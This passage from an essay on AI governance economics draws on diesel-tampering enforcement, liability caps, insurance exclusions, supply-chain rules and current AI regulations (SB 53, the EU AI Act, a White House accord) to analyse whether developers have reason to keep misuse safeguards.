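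The truck's owner pays for the controls, but they protect the people who breathe the exhaust. A filter can clog and cost thousands of dollars to replace, and a truck without one may use less fuel and produce more power. Drivers could therefore benefit from removing the controls even if they had no competitors, and a haulage firm that removed them could also undercut rivals that obeyed the law.

Tampering was hard to detect because many states don't test diesel exhaust and an altered truck looks much like any other. In 2020 the maximum federal civil penalty for an individual who tampered with a truck was about $4,800. If removing the emissions controls saved an owner $3,000, the chance of paying the full penalty would have had to exceed 62% for the owner to lose money on average. The actual chance was tiny because the EPA mostly pursued the companies that made, sold or installed the parts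 used for tampering.

From fiscal year 2020 to 2023, the EPA made these parts an enforcement priority. It concluded 172 civil cases with $55.5 million in penalties, or about $100 for each truck in its estimate, and completed 17 criminal cases. The campaign raised costs for sellers, but in 2024 a federal judge dismissed the government's case against eBay over sales of more than 343,000 such devices. The judge ruled that the law shielded the site from liability for its users' listings. In January 2026, the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with trucks' diagnostic systems, though civil cases could continue.

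The diesel case shows that a legal duty does little to protect a safeguard when the operator expects no consequences for breaking the law. Still, about 85% of the trucks kept their controls. Some owners were presumably obeying the law or protecting a warranty, and others never got around to removing the factory-fitted equipment. Such inertia protects AI misuse filters less, because a developer can quickly switch them off.

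### Harm larger than the firm

As Shavell showed, liability also deters a firm less once the potential harm exceeds its assets. A firm worth $50 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of harm can lose at most $50 billion, or 5% of the total, even if it is certain to lose in court. Suppose a safeguard reduces the chance of this disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $10 billion in expected harm but saves the firm only $500 million. If the safeguard costs $600 million, a selfish firm drops it, although the benefit to everyone is nearly 17 times the cost. Doubling the damages to $2 trillion would not change the firm's decision, because it could still lose only $50 billion.

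The same firm would bear the whole cost of a $1 billion accident. Liability can therefore give the firm good reason to protect users in distress but much weaker reason to prevent a catastrophe.

The largest developers seem better able to pay, but a catastrophe would probably leave the company responsible with little to sell to pay its victims. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported in September that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion. Most of that value consists of expected future profits, which a catastrophe would probably destroy.

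*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear operators' liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Victims can count on quick compensation up to that amount, but the cap does not reduce the damage beyond it. The paper suggests offering AI developers a similar cap in return for federal certification of their safety practices. Preventing the largest losses would then depend heavily on certification, because the cap reduces the share of those losses that developers bear.

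Kierans and colleagues also cite a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat owner negligent for not carrying a working radio, although most tugs didn't carry one. If courts treat AI the same way, a developer that relaxes a filter because a rival has none could still be liable. Several companies have written that excuse into their safety frameworks, and such rulings would weaken it.

### Insurance, and insurers' retreat

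With insurance, an operator that removes a safeguard can face a higher premium long before any accident. If a filter reduces an insurer's expected claims by $20 million a year, the insurer can charge an operator without the filter $20 million a year more. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the operator uses the filter. Otherwise, the operator pays the same premium with or without it, and has less reason to keep it than an uninsured operator would.

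Some insurers are instead leaving AI out of their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for losses from generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet.

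An insurance exclusion should encourage safety at a company with plenty of money, because the company can no longer pass its losses to an insurer. It does much less at a small firm, which can go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. Both kinds of firm also lose an outsider who might have inspected their safeguards. A government could restore that check by requiring insurance as a condition of release, but insurers almost certainly would not sell coverage for a $1 trillion catastrophe.

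### Rules on only one part of the supply chain

A law can also put the cost on the wrong party. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a game in which a developer builds a general model and a specialist, such as a healthcare company, adapts it. The developer moves first. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue.

Suppose each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the two companies split equally. Each company's costs rise with the square of the number of points it adds, so 25 points cost $6.25 million and 40 points cost $16 million.

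| Minimum safety required by law | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75m | $18.75m |
| 40 in total, from the specialist | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20m | $4m |
| 40 from the developer and 80 in total | 40 | 40 | 80 | $24m | $24m |

In the second row, the developer knows that the law will force the specialist to reach 40 points, so it stops spending on safety and the product becomes less safe than it was without the law. In the third row, neither the developer nor the specialist can leave the safety work to the other, and both earn more. Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules on the specialist can backfire like this across a broad class of cases, while rules on the developer alone do not.

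The model treats safety as a single quantity that both companies can add to. In practice, a hospital can't easily add a missing safeguard against biological weapons to an AI model it rents. Rules that leave such safeguards to the developer's customers would probably fail even without this effect.

### Rules now in place for the most capable models

The main Californian and European rules for advanced models apply to developers, so they avoid that mistake. They differ greatly in how much a developer loses by breaking them.

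| Rule | What it asks | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, and protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
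| White House Accord, signed September 2026 | Six companies set up internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight | No legal penalty |

For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $900 million. That could justify keeping a $50 million safeguard if removing it carried more than about a 6% chance of the full fine. A single Californian penalty would be too small to justify that expense, even if the state were certain to impose it.

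SB 53 mainly makes a company's own promises legally binding. This makes the promises harder to break quietly, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise promising less. The law has more effect on incident reporting, which companies could previously skip without penalty. The EU's rules require companies to reduce the risk itself, but fines go to public funds, not to victims. The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

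The accord relies on the companies to police themselves. President Trump called it morally binding, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text allows for later laws. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have since agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

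- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline. The accord may still expose companies to some loss of their own. A company that missed a date would embarrass itself in front of an administration that buys AI and has already shown, in its dispute with Anthropic, how much it can hurt a supplier. The accord could also matter in court. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already influence what American judges consider reasonable care, so a victim's lawyer might ask why a company ignored controls that its chief executive had agreed to. But judging by Gan's model, none of this removes the advantage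 of going faster.

### Who ends up paying

Critics object that such costs fall on the wrong companies, because a careful firm that documents its risks creates evidence a court can use against it, while a careless firm has no such records to hand over. British experience adds to the worry. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to Parliament, reports 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the others are small services based overseas, and some have organised their businesses to avoid enforcement.

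Compliance costs can also favour large companies. A $10 million safety programme takes 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million, but only about 0.03% of the revenue of a developer that earns $30 billion. Established companies might therefore welcome rules that their future competitors can't afford to follow.

The objection about size applies less to the rules in the table than to regulation in general. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and European fines grow with turnover. Liability favours small firms, since a company with few assets has little to lose. If a start-up can't afford the safeguards for a model that could cause mass casualties, keeping that model off the market may be the right result.

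How such a law affects careful firms depends on enforcement. Kierans and colleagues argue that good records reduce a responsible company's liability, because it can show that it took reasonable care. A common rule also helps a company that already pays for a safeguard by making its rivals pay too, unless they can ignore the rule. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay their fines, because they tend to have assets in Britain that bailiffs can seize. Fines are easier to collect from leading AI developers than from an anonymous website, but a small company abroad that retrains a published model may be as hard to fine as the website.
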